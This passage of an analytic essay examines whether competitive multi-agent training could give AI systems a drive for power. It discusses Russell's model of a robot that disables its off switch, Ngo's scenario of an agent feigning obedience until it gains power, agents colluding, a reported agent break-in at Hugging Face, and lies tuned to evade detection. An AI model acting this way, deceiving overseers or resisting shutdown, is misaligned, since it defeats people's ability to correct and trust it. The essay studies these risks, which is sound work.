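Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more pessimistic about two-player games with opposed interests. They cite 2020 work by Czarnecki and colleagues to report that as players become more skilled, the range of useful strategies shrinks to a few that beat one another in a cycle. The players then stop having new experiences. Other multi-agent systems also usually settle into a fixed or repeating pattern. Competition for scarce resources can push agents out of a poor pattern, but it often doesn't lead them to solutions that require cooperation.

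Other animals also have rivals, yet only humans have accumulated inventions on a large scale. Leibo and colleagues suggest that long cultural memory made the difference, because people who remember old solutions are less likely to keep cycling through them. Larger populations produce and preserve more inventions, and useful inventions in turn support larger populations. They also describe self-domestication, in which groups punish aggressive members, sometimes by killing them. Over generations people become less aggressive and more tolerant of strangers, which may help communication and make punishment easier to organise. If this account is right, social pressure selected against aggression as a means of gaining dominance, which complicates step 2.

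Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues list "Machiavellian selection" as one of several processes that could keep an AI system learning. Others include competition for resources, arms races, learning from others and cumulative culture (the build-up of knowledge over generations). Their account of Machiavellian selection follows the broad reading of the hypothesis, which combines competition with cooperation. Lasting relationships make it possible to return favours, and this creates opportunities to cheat and reasons to detect cheats.

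They give culture and cooperation more weight than rivalry. In their view, cumulative culture produced human technology and knowledge, and brain size limited any Machiavellian arms race until language let people store knowledge outside a single head. They also discuss individuals that joined into larger cooperative units, as cells did when they formed animals. Such units can divide work and suppress conflict among their members, but the members may become simpler. Workers in highly cooperative insect colonies, for instance, have smaller brains.

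Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think a system combining all these processes is more likely to keep innovating than one built on any of them alone. They suggest engineering some parts, such as curiosity, and letting others emerge from interactions among agents. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and they don't specify how much rivalry such a system would need.

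## Whether the wish to dominate comes from social life, 2019–2026

An agent that learns to beat its rivals does not necessarily want to rule over anyone. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that intelligence and the wish to dominate have separate origins, and that machines can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. He thinks evolution made humans seek power, which is close to step 2 of the argument, but he rejects the conclusion because machines have no such history.

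### An adaptation machines never needed

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They find this mistake understandable because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank, which helped them have offspring. But they see intelligence as a means of reaching goals that, like horns, doesn't itself create a drive to dominate. They argue that natural selection gave animals their goals, including survival. Since AI systems didn't evolve this way, they needed no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

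LeCun and Zador support this by comparing animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, although males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

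Elephants are a reasonable example of intelligent animals that do not seek dominance, but they are not evidence that the wish to dominate comes from social life. If anything, they are evidence against this, since the more sociable sex is less domineering.

LeCun made that connection more explicitly in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where he said that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies. He said that orangutans are intelligent but not social, and "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". He has also compared future AI systems to the advisers of political and business leaders. In a tweet quoted by Futurism, he pointed out that such advisers are often smarter than the people they work for. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because some advisers want their leader's job.

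At a conference in India in February 2026, LeCun said that the human desire for domination comes from "us being social animals who crave prestige". According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he added that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", which he was sure people would not do.

### Rank among orangutans

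Adult male orangutans take two forms. Flanged males have large cheek pads and a throat sac that they use to make loud "long calls". They can be twice the size of unflanged males, who lack these features but can still father offspring. An unflanged male may become flanged, sometimes after many years, but never changes back. Flanged males do not tolerate one another, and either keep apart or fight.

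Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, recorded encounters at Gunung Palung in Borneo in which a second male came upon a male and a female together. The newcomer displaced the first male in 60 per cent of encounters if the first male was unflanged, and in 10 per cent if he was flanged. No unflanged male displaced a flanged one. Some males gave way without aggression, but fights are common. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that 81 per cent of the males followed for at least five days at the same site had wounds from other orangutans. If behaviour reflects desire, LeCun's statement is wrong about males.

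Whether the males have a hierarchy is less clear. In 3,434 hours of watching flanged males, Scott and colleagues saw only six interactions between two flanged males. These were consistent with a stable ranking but too few to construct one. At Tuanan, also in Borneo, van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues (2023) found in *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* that dominance shifted even within short periods and poorly predicted which males fathered offspring. The successful fathers tended to be older and to spend more time in the area. Males there seldom meet, partly because long calls let them avoid each other. The calls remain individually distinctive over at least 300 metres, so even these solitary animals may know who their rivals are.

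Researchers report steadier ranks on Sumatra, where orangutans live at higher densities and are more sociable. Dunkel, Arora and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, explain that the locally dominant flanged male there attracts females by calling. If another flanged male calls, the dominant one is likely to chase him away. An unflanged male can search for females quietly, so he may do better to put off growing flanges until he has a chance of becoming dominant himself. One Sumatran male grew flanges after an intruder overthrew the dominant male, and then challenged the intruder. In their own data, Dunkel and colleagues counted one male growing flanges in 58 male-years of observation on Sumatra, against four in 35 on Borneo. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a secure dominant male discourages others from maturing.

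None of this shows that male orangutans are solitary tyrants. *No More Sneaking Around* (Kralick 2026) shows that writers on human evolution still rely on an outdated picture that defined unflanged males by sexual aggression. Kralick notes that flanged males severely injure one another, but their ranges overlap and they do not necessarily defend territories.

Male orangutans fight over mates without living in groups. A female gives birth only about once every 7.6 years, so many males compete for very few chances to reproduce, and this seems to be enough to make them aggressive. LeCun could fairly reply that fighting over a mate is different from wanting to rule, although the chimpanzees at Arnhem also struggled partly over matings. The difference between the islands also gives him some support, since more frequent contact may turn scattered fights into lasting ranks.

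This evidence is consistent with LeCun's basic claim that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate, but less so with his claim that the drive belongs to hierarchical societies. Byrne thought that social complexity requires individuals who know one another, but he was explaining intelligence, not the drive to dominate. If competition for something scarce is enough to produce that drive, short contests in AI training between agents that never meet again might produce it too.

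### Status through force and status through skill

In his 2026 remark, LeCun treats domination and prestige as much the same thing. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished them in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), defining dominance as rank that an individual takes by force or threat and prestige as rank that others freely grant for skill or knowledge.

Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige as a result of learning from others. Someone who wants to copy an excellent hunter has to stay close enough to watch, and the hunter has little reason to allow this. Learners therefore offer deference, such as praise, gifts or help, in exchange for access. The people most worth copying attract the most followers. Admirers seek out a prestigious individual and watch closely, whereas subordinates keep away from a dominant one. Other primates have dominance, but prestige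 depends on the kind of cultural learning at which humans excel.

A person who craves prestige has to be useful, or at least seem useful. Competition for status can therefore encourage help as well as bullying. Suppose two AI agents earn reward when people choose to consult them. If people can judge the advice and go elsewhere, the agents compete by giving better advice. If instead the agents earn reward by controlling a single resource, each gains by shutting the other out. According to Step 2, competition produced status-seeking, but we can't infer from this which kind of status an agent would seek.

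Prestige also carries risks. When people cannot judge the advice, an agent can gain as much by faking expertise as by having it. Even an agent that earned its reputation honestly could gain more influence than its task requires, which is power-seeking without threats or force.

### Reasons to seek power without a drive

The main reply to LeCun is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This argument does not depend on primates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it to LeCun and Zador in a Facebook discussion of their article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the discussion.

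Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is any chance that the human will intervene, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

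To see why, let the coffee be worth 1 and let $p$ be the probability that the human switches the robot off. Let $k$ be whatever the robot expects to lose by pressing the button. Its expected rewards are

$$\text{leave the human alone: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{press the button: } 1-k$$

In Russell's model $k$ is zero, so even a 1 per cent chance of being switched off makes pressing the button better, with an expected payoff of 1 rather than 0.99. If $k$ is larger than $p$, the robot does better to leave the human alone.

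In effect, Zador objected that $k$ would be large, because people might retaliate or might already have built robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot too powerful to be harmed by retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided.

LeCun argued that designers would make $k$ large on purpose. He said they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more. He also said that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would always win if it had similar computing resources. He claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, because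 otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate.

The last point is weak even apart from the fighting males. An animal that finds its own fruit gains little by controlling others, so even under instrumental convergence it has little reason to try. The point about safeguards is better, and much of the debate was about it. LeCun compared safeguards to laws, which people revise when they go wrong, and gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

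Russell's model refutes the idea that self-preservation requires an evolved instinct. It cannot show how often real systems will resist shutdown, because that depends on their goals, safeguards and how well they plan. In 2019, LeCun could add that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but this is no longer true. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that such agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the fault lay with the badly designed "sandboxes" meant to contain them. If so, the incident fits Russell's account quite well, because the agents needed no wish to dominate to cross a boundary while pursuing their task. It also fits LeCun's view that better engineering would have prevented the break-in.

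### How competition could supply the drive

An agent that seeks power only as a means should stop when power is no longer useful, as with the robot that has delivered its coffee. A drive lasts longer, since someone who loves rank will pursue it even when it brings no other benefit. Competitive training would therefore add to the danger Russell describes if it turned a useful tactic into a lasting disposition that the agent carried into noncompetitive tasks.

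In LeCun's account, primates evolved a drive to dominate because ancestors who had it did better in competition with others. If he is right, training AI agents in social competition could give them such a drive without anyone intending it, a possibility that the phrase "if we hardwire it" overlooks. Ngo has since described how training might instil motives of this kind. CICERO's broken promises, from LeCun's time as Meta's chief AI scientist, are a milder example of behaviour that emerged in training without anyone choosing to build it in, although competition may not have caused them.

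LeCun could resist this conclusion if training could not change an agent's basic goals. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his design for an AI system meant to work this way. One fixed part of the system scores the agent's situation, as pain and pleasure do in animals, while a trainable part learns to predict future scores. LeCun writes that the fixed part "must be immutable and not subject to learning", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of the guardrails LeCun wants to build in, including subservience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as "Don't run people over." In such a system, rivalry could teach an agent new tactics without changing its ultimate goals.

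But fixed goals can still give an agent reasons to seek power. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines some of LeCun's proposed drives in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A robot built to avoid "hunger", meaning a low battery, has reason to take control of its own power supply if people might refuse to recharge it. Empathy is supposed to counteract such motives, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to program it. If a fixed component rewarded the robot whenever people nearby seemed happy and grateful, it could earn a high score by keeping them drugged. The scenario is far-fetched, but the objection is fair because LeCun's design describes empathy in only a few phrases.

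LeCun's position also contains a tension. In the 2019 debate, he insisted that people must be able to update a machine's objectives when something goes wrong, and he proposed a trainable part of the objective for this purpose. His later design prevents both learning and outside intervention from changing the fixed part. Corrections would then have to go into the trainable part, which competition could also alter.

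Today's language models also have no separate, protected set of goals. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the same numbers that store a model's knowledge and skills. To defend his position for these models, LeCun would need evidence that competition doesn't give them a lasting wish for power, or that later training reliably removes any such wish.

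## The prediction that multi-agent training makes dangerous AI, 2020–2021

In the 2020 post *Multi-agent safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described how competition might give AI systems a lasting desire for power that nobody had designed into them. The short post was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, published in January 2021, makes four claims about how people might train AGI and four about what could go wrong once many such systems are in use. The warning drawn from primates depends on the claims about training. Recent incidents do not directly test those claims. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three prominent ones that involved several agents, but agents that act together need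 not have trained as rivals.

### Motives that the reward does not mention

Ngo thought it might be very difficult to design enough suitable tasks for an AI system to develop general intelligence, but that an autocurriculum could supply them. He took this possibility seriously because he thought competition had supplied such tasks during human evolution, while the benefits of cooperation had led to language and shared knowledge.

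Suppose agents in a virtual world earn reward only for gathering virtual food. To gather more than their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Their designers want these skills rather than the food, but the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly. Ngo therefore predicted that researchers would pick an unimportant reward that made agents compete and cooperate, and let the skills emerge.

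This would be a problem for safety, because most safety methods relied on designing a reward for good behaviour. In Ngo's virtual world, much of the pressure on an agent comes from the other agents, so the designers' choice of reward may have little effect on its behaviour. The designers could add a penalty for bad behaviour, but it is unclear what should count as bad. If one agent tricks another out of some virtual food, it has harmed nobody, and it may have practised a skill that the designers wanted.

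Motives could emerge in the same way. If agents play ten different games, each with its own winning tactic, and spare resources are useful in nine of them, training reinforces each tactic in one game but reinforces gathering resources in nine. Ngo expected that gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost any contest, and that agents might therefore pursue them as "core motivations". He also thought it plausible that competition had produced much of the deception, manipulation and desire for power found in humans. This is step 2 of the argument, and *Eight claims* offers no new evidence for it.

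OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents bear out what Ngo wrote about skills, but they are not evidence about motives.

### The agent that becomes a chief executive

People can learn to run a company in a few years, although evolution never selected them for it. Ngo attributed this to general abilities that humans had already evolved, such as abstract thought, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds. He expected AGI to develop similarly, through long training among rivals followed by a little "fine-tuning" (further training on a real task).

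Fine-tuning would be short enough for people to supervise closely. But it might be too short to change what the agent wanted, just as a few years of education leave people's biological drives in place.

In Ngo's example, an agent has learned to amass resources because this reliably helped it against its rivals. Its developers then fine-tune it to be a chief executive, a job in which they do not want it to hoard resources for itself. Ngo saw two possible outcomes:

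- The agent gives up the goal of amassing resources.
- The agent keeps the goal, but realises that it can amass more in the long run by pretending to be obedient until it has more power.

In both cases, the developers appear to have a good chief executive. Ngo thought the pretence was more likely because it requires only one more inference, whereas the honest outcome requires fine-tuning to remove a goal that earlier training had reinforced many times.

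The example shows clearly that a pretender who behaves exactly like a sincere agent earns the same reward, so rewarding good behaviour cannot favour the sincere one. Ngo's reason for thinking the pretence more likely is weaker. Fine-tuning adjusts an agent in many small steps rather than choosing between two finished agents by counting the inferences each has to make. Whenever the agent hoards openly, these adjustments push against hoarding. To escape this pressure, the agent must know that it is in training, expect more power later and value that future power above what it could take now. If it cannot yet reason like this when fine-tuning begins, it may lose the motive to hoard before it learns to hide it.

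A third possibility is that the agent keeps the motive but acts on it only in situations that resemble the original games. Ngo gave a reason to expect this in a discussion of *AGI safety from first principles*, a longer work from 2020. People who want a coffee don't usually order ten to make sure that at least one arrives. They pursue the goal within its normal context, and Ngo saw no reason why an AI could not do the same. An agent that hoarded food among rivals might then have no interest in hoarding a company's money.

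The same work describes how the motive could instead carry over to new settings. An agent always rewarded for accumulating resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible, and agents trained against one another in a small world might still try to outcompete each other in a much larger one. Either outcome is possible, and only experiments on carry-over can show which is more common.

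### How this differs from instrumental convergence

Ngo distinguished his argument from instrumental convergence, which he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's argument is about agents that already have goals, such as Russell's robot, which switches off the human so that it can deliver the coffee. Ngo's argument is about how agents acquire goals during training. His chief executive wants resources because wanting them was useful during training.

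The two arguments lead to different precautions. If an agent seeks power only as a means, its designers can make it safer by giving it a modest goal that requires little power. This would not help if training had already made power one of the agent's goals. In that case, the designers would do better to change the training, for instance by removing the contests that rewarded hoarding.

An agent that wants power for its own sake can also be dangerous without much foresight. Instrumental convergence matters most for agents that make long, large-scale plans, but *AGI safety from first principles* points out that humans took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many people each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. We can't tell from human history which argument matters more, because evolution gave people both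 a drive for power and the ability to see its uses.

Competition could make both problems worse. Ngo expected agents in complex competitive worlds to benefit from considering more plans, over longer periods, than their rivals did, which would also make them better at noticing when power would help them. Instrumental convergence implies that an agent has a reason to keep its goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it has stopped pursuing. Ngo discusses this protection of goals in a later post, *Coalitional agency*. In the chief executive's case, rivalry produced the desire for resources, and the chief executive hides that desire from its developers because revealing it would make it harder to satisfy.

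### Whether rivals would also learn honesty

One commenter on *Eight claims* pointed out that honesty had also evolved among competing humans, and was unsure whether a system trained only to answer people's questions would be more or less deceptive than one trained among other agents. Another reader replied that honesty had evolved because groups benefited when members could make believable commitments or when lying put the liar at a disadvantage. Agents that train together might face a similar pressure to be honest, but an agent trained without other agents, among people who don't adapt to it, would not.

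This gives some reason to hope that agents would be honest with one another, but much less reason to expect them to be honest with people. The same reader thought deception would almost certainly work better than honesty when an AI dealt with humans. It would probably also work better among AI systems, because by default their training would not favour honest groups over dishonest ones.

The discussion turned to altruism, and a commenter quoted an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Suppose a rare gene makes people jump into rivers to save drowning children, and one rescuer in ten drowns. Ten rescues then lose one copy of the gene. If the children are the rescuers' own children, brothers or sisters, each has an even chance of carrying the gene, so ten rescues save five copies. They save 2.5 copies if the children are nephews or grandchildren, and 1.25 if they are first cousins. For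 more distant relatives, the rescues lose more copies than they save.

Reinforcement learning does not include this calculation unless the designers add it. In self-play an agent may face an exact copy of itself, but if its reward depends only on its own score, training does not reward it for helping the copy. Ngo thought the easiest way to encourage cooperation was to make each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards. Even then, agents might learn to value resources, because resources are useful for helping others as well as themselves.

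In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperators refuse to help the cheats they detect. This suggests that for agents to learn honesty towards people in the same way, the training would also have to include people, or good stand-ins for them, who could catch lies and withhold something the agents wanted. Supervising honesty among the agents might be even harder. Another commenter on *Eight claims* pointed out that people have a clear idea of what it means to manipulate a human harmfully, but do not know how to detect one agent manipulating another.

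Even honesty among agents might not benefit people. According to *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a recent forum post, developers now train AI systems to coordinate on coding projects too large for a single agent, and this will make the systems altruistic towards one another. The post argues that it is unnatural to expect AI systems to cooperate with people but not with each other. If so, agents that learned to be loyal to each other could help each other deceive their users.

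### Selecting for obedience

Since the designers could not say what good behaviour meant in a virtual world, Ngo proposed training agents there to have a motive that would be good in the real world. He chose obedience to humans, meaning following the spirit of an instruction and not just its wording. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the virtual world, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying.

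The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. If a person tells a hungry agent to give its food to a rival, the agent must choose between obeying and eating. The instructions need not resemble what people actually want done, and some could even be the opposite, so that agents learn to follow instructions rather than to like certain results. Ngo also wanted the instructions to come very clearly and directly from humans. He argued that evolution had failed to make people care about spreading their genes as such because the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to learn easily.

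He later described another version in which two agents share a reward. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task that it cannot complete alone, and a worker receives only short commands from the planner. The instructions change partway through, and each worker trains with many different planners. The worker therefore does best if it keeps listening to the planner, and any project of its own, such as building a stockpile, will eventually interfere with this. Ngo recognised that the worker might learn to obey artificial agents but not humans. He suggested including people in some of the training, though he expected this to be too expensive for more than a small part of the training.

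Readers of *Multi-agent safety* raised several objections. One warned that agents might satisfy the measure of obedience without obeying. If a program tells agents to jump and selects those that stay off the ground longest, they will learn to climb trees or leap off cliffs. Rivals could also exploit obedience. In a population that obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not given in exactly the usual form, and they might ignore a real person who phrased a request differently.

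The same reader also worried that agents might obey only because they wanted to live and knew that disobedience would kill them. Once they left the simulation, they would have no reason to keep obeying. Another commenter pointed out that this outcome follows from Ngo's own reasoning about the chief executive. If an extra inference is easier to learn than a new goal, agents that already value survival and resources will learn that obedience helps them get both.

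Ngo replied that the two cases differed in timing. Fine-tuning a chief executive might begin when 99 per cent of training was over, while obedience training could begin at 20 per cent, before other motives grew so strong. He thought 99 per cent was probably too low, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation make up much less than 1 per cent of the time since the first mammals. He added that instructions in a virtual world can directly oppose an agent's existing motives, which is much harder to arrange for a chief executive. But he agreed that the problem was still a concern.

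The point about timing is reasonable, but the point about opposing motives helps less than it seems to. An agent that gives up its food to avoid a worse penalty is still acting in its own interest, and it earns the same reward as an agent that simply wants to obey. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch what each does when it believes disobedience will go unpunished.

### Ngo's doubts and the assumptions of 2020

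Ngo presented these ideas as tentative. *Eight claims* states that he did not believe all eight were true as written. *Shaping safer goals*, his introduction to the series that includes *Multi-agent safety*, calls its proposed techniques "speculative brainstorming". In *AGI safety from first principles*, he wrote that the overall effect of interactions among many agents was very hard to predict, because such interactions had also produced altruism in humans.

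In the discussion of *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he wrote that almost all arguments are bad, especially those about the future, and that an argument deserves even moderate confidence only after people have examined its assumptions at length. He called a single blog post scrutinising an argument "just about the lowest possible standard". By early 2021, the argument about multi-agent training had received a few pages of comments, so by his standard it deserved attention but not much confidence.

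Ngo thought that systems trained to answer questions or do other limited tasks would pursue goals less actively than systems trained among rivals, and would therefore be safer. Wei Dai, another participant in the 2020 discussion, rejected the general idea that AI is safer when it pursues goals less actively. Dai thought that most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe and that only a few very specific designs would be both feasible and safe. If Dai is right, avoiding rivalry in training would not be enough to make a system safe, though rivalry could still make it more dangerous.

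Ngo did not later withdraw the prediction, but he put little weight on it. In 2022, he told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that researchers should first solve the problem for a single agent, without relying on "messy multi-agent dynamics" to make things go well. He still thought that the environment in which a mind develops affects what it becomes good at. He said that humans are better suited to gathering resources and fighting than to mathematical research because of the environment they evolved in. He hoped that AI systems would surpass people at useful intellectual work before surpassing them at seeking power. When Filan asked whether obedient AI might help tyrants, Ngo agreed that this was worrying and saw it as a problem for AI governance.

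In 2020, Ngo found it fairly plausible that AGI would emerge from long training in rich simulated worlds, where agents would acquire their motives from scratch by competing. Of the prediction's assumptions, this one has aged worst. Ngo also saw another possibility in OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which he thought came closer than any other AI system at the time to his picture of long general training followed by a little specialisation. He doubted, however, that it was useful to speak of GPT-3's "motivations". In *Eight claims*, he noted that GPT-3 had learned language directly through training, while humans had developed it because it helped them to survive and reproduce.

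Language models became the main route toward AGI. In *What just happened?*, a recent post about the role of safety researchers in speeding up AI, Ngo writes that AGI is now much closer and that nobody had to learn anything fundamentally new about intelligence to get this close. His history covers ever larger language models and training on human feedback, not agents competing in simulated worlds.

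Ngo's argument predicts something different if a language model competes with other agents only after long training on human text. Competition then plays the role that fine-tuning played in the chief executive example. Ngo doubted that brief fine-tuning would remove an old motive, and for the same reason we can doubt that brief competition would instil a deep new one. Competitive training would probably have to be long, or build on tendencies the model had already picked up from people, to have the effect he feared.

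## How training a language model differs from primate evolution

A language model has already learned many human strategies by the time it first competes with another agent, because it has trained on novels about betrayal, advice on haggling, and histories of wars and elections. The simulated males in Gavrilets and Vose's model started with no strategies, and thousands of generations passed before their arms race began. This is one of several differences between training and evolution. Some make the warning drawn from primates more worrying, and others weaken it.

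### Deceit that comes from text

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that it amplifies the most profitable behaviour available, even if the agent rarely does it, but that a complex behaviour that must arise by accident may take far too long to appear. Suppose a model bargains 50,000 times during training. If it initially bluffs in one negotiation in a hundred, because people in its training text sometimes bluff, there are 500 bluffs to reward. If a bluff could arise only from a random string of words, there would probably be none.

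Pretraining therefore increases the danger at step 3, since even mild competitive pressure may make deceit common. It also makes the argument less dependent on step 2, because a model could learn deceit from human writing whether or not competition made primates deceitful. The essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out that a model fresh from pretraining can imitate many badly behaved characters, such as "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

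Human writing contains many examples of deception, but also many of people keeping promises and condemning cheats, so pretraining gives a model both deceptive and honest strategies. Competition can amplify the honest ones if they earn more reward, so the outcome depends heavily on what is rewarded.

### One learning process instead of two

Evolution shapes behaviour indirectly by selecting genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself. When a monkey that has learned to scream for food dies, the trick is lost unless another monkey has picked it up. Training a language model, by contrast, directly adjusts the numbers that produce its behaviour. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each number would improve the model's score, and makes those changes.

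The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this difference makes human evolution useless for predicting AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about a hypothetical moment when AI capabilities leap ahead and safety methods stop working. People who expect such a leap often cite humans, whose abilities grew rapidly within a tiny part of evolutionary history.

Pope attributes humans' rapid advance to culture, which preserved some of the learning that had previously been lost at death. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Most animals lose all of these adjustments when they die, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers have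 no comparable source of lost learning to recover, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model and keep what it learns.

Pope applies the same reasoning to values. People do not generally try to spread their genes as widely as possible, which some researchers take as a sign that AI systems will not adopt their designers' goals either. But evolution did not supervise what each brain learned. Pope argues that to get the same result, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards left out human goals, give it billions of times more learning than the process overseeing it, and never intervene. A reader's summary of Pope's longer post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, uses ice cream as an example. Natural selection could not act against our ancestors' liking for ice cream because there wasn't any, whereas developers can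 penalise an unwanted behaviour when it appears.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a case can still be evidence after we understand its mechanism. If people had turned out to care mostly about spreading their genes, that would have been good news about AI, so the fact that they don't should be slightly bad news.

The objection is correct, but Pope's rule is still a good one. A lesson from evolution applies to AI training only to the extent that training shares the mechanism behind it. This rule is less damaging to the Machiavellian hypothesis than to the arguments Pope had in mind, because the hypothesis relies on rivalry between learners of similar skill, which designers can build into training whenever they like. The question in step 3 is whether they have done so.

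Adjusting a model's weights directly reduces the danger in one way, because developers can work on a bad behaviour without waiting for a lucky mutation. It increases the danger in another, because a network has no clear line between a learned habit and an inherited inclination. A bluff that earns reward in training changes the weights that every later copy of the model will use, whereas a monkey's learned trick usually dies with it.

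Pope also predicts that rewarding a model for an action in one situation will mainly make it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. This bears on step 4, the claim about carry-over. The prediction is reassuring for a model that learns to bluff at poker and then writes code, but less so for one that learns to bluff in bargaining games and then negotiates with a customer, because those two tasks are more alike.

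### Breeders and their wishes

Developers choose which behaviour to reward in training, whereas no one chose which apes would reproduce. This is probably the strongest reason to expect less danger from training than from evolution. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the developers' control will last.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects this to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that spread their own designs, often at others' expense. This doesn't require intent, so a program that puts people out of work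 can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent will tend to do better because it can do everything the first can and more. Owners will also switch off a system they can do without more readily than one their whole business depends on. Neither example requires agents to train against one another. Hendrycks reaches much the same conclusion as the warning based on primates, but he argues from competition between companies, so his argument could succeed even if step 3 failed.

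In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions. Dogs that attack people are often killed or kept from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. They accept that blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but they think AI development is closer to domestication, in which people control reproduction. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. They add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for deadliness.

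Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix, where he argues that companies under pressure select what keeps them competitive, which may be quite different from what they would choose freely. Boudry and Friederich respond that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents can ruin a company.

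The comparison with aviation works best for harm that customers can see, such as a plane crash. Customers don't notice a successful lie, and Hendrycks points out that a system can win users merely by appearing useful. The market may therefore be worse at removing deceit than most other faults.

A clever system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection close to circular, because the system would already have to be selfish, and selfishness is what natural selection was supposed to explain. They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations of AI without developers noticing and selecting against it. Both points are fair against Hendrycks, but the first is weaker against Ngo's prediction, because a language model could first pick up some selfishness from human text or from training among rivals, without any natural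 selection.

Domestication also doesn't rule out step 3. Developers who reward a model for beating other agents are breeding it to win, and fighting dogs may then be the better comparison. Unlike evolution, they can still add a penalty for deceit. *Selective breeding* makes the related point that human brains come with fixed rewards, including some for bullying, cheating and lying, while developers can decide what a model finds rewarding. But they can decide badly. In the essay's example, a model trained to please its users may learn to endorse their delusions.

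A penalty for deceit works only if the designers detect enough of it. Suppose a lie gains an agent 2 points and the designers take away 5 whenever they catch one. If they catch 60 per cent of lies, the average lie earns 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and training discourages lying. If the agent stumbles on a kind of lie that they catch only 20 per cent of the time, it earns an average of 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, and training encourages it. The penalty then replaces lies that are easy to catch with lies that are harder to catch. In this example, the designers need to catch more than 40 per cent of every kind of lie the agent might try.

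Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, they would have "gone feral", like escaped farm animals, and blind selection could take over. We should then expect the systems to be selfish and to resist being switched off.

### Games that end too soon for politics

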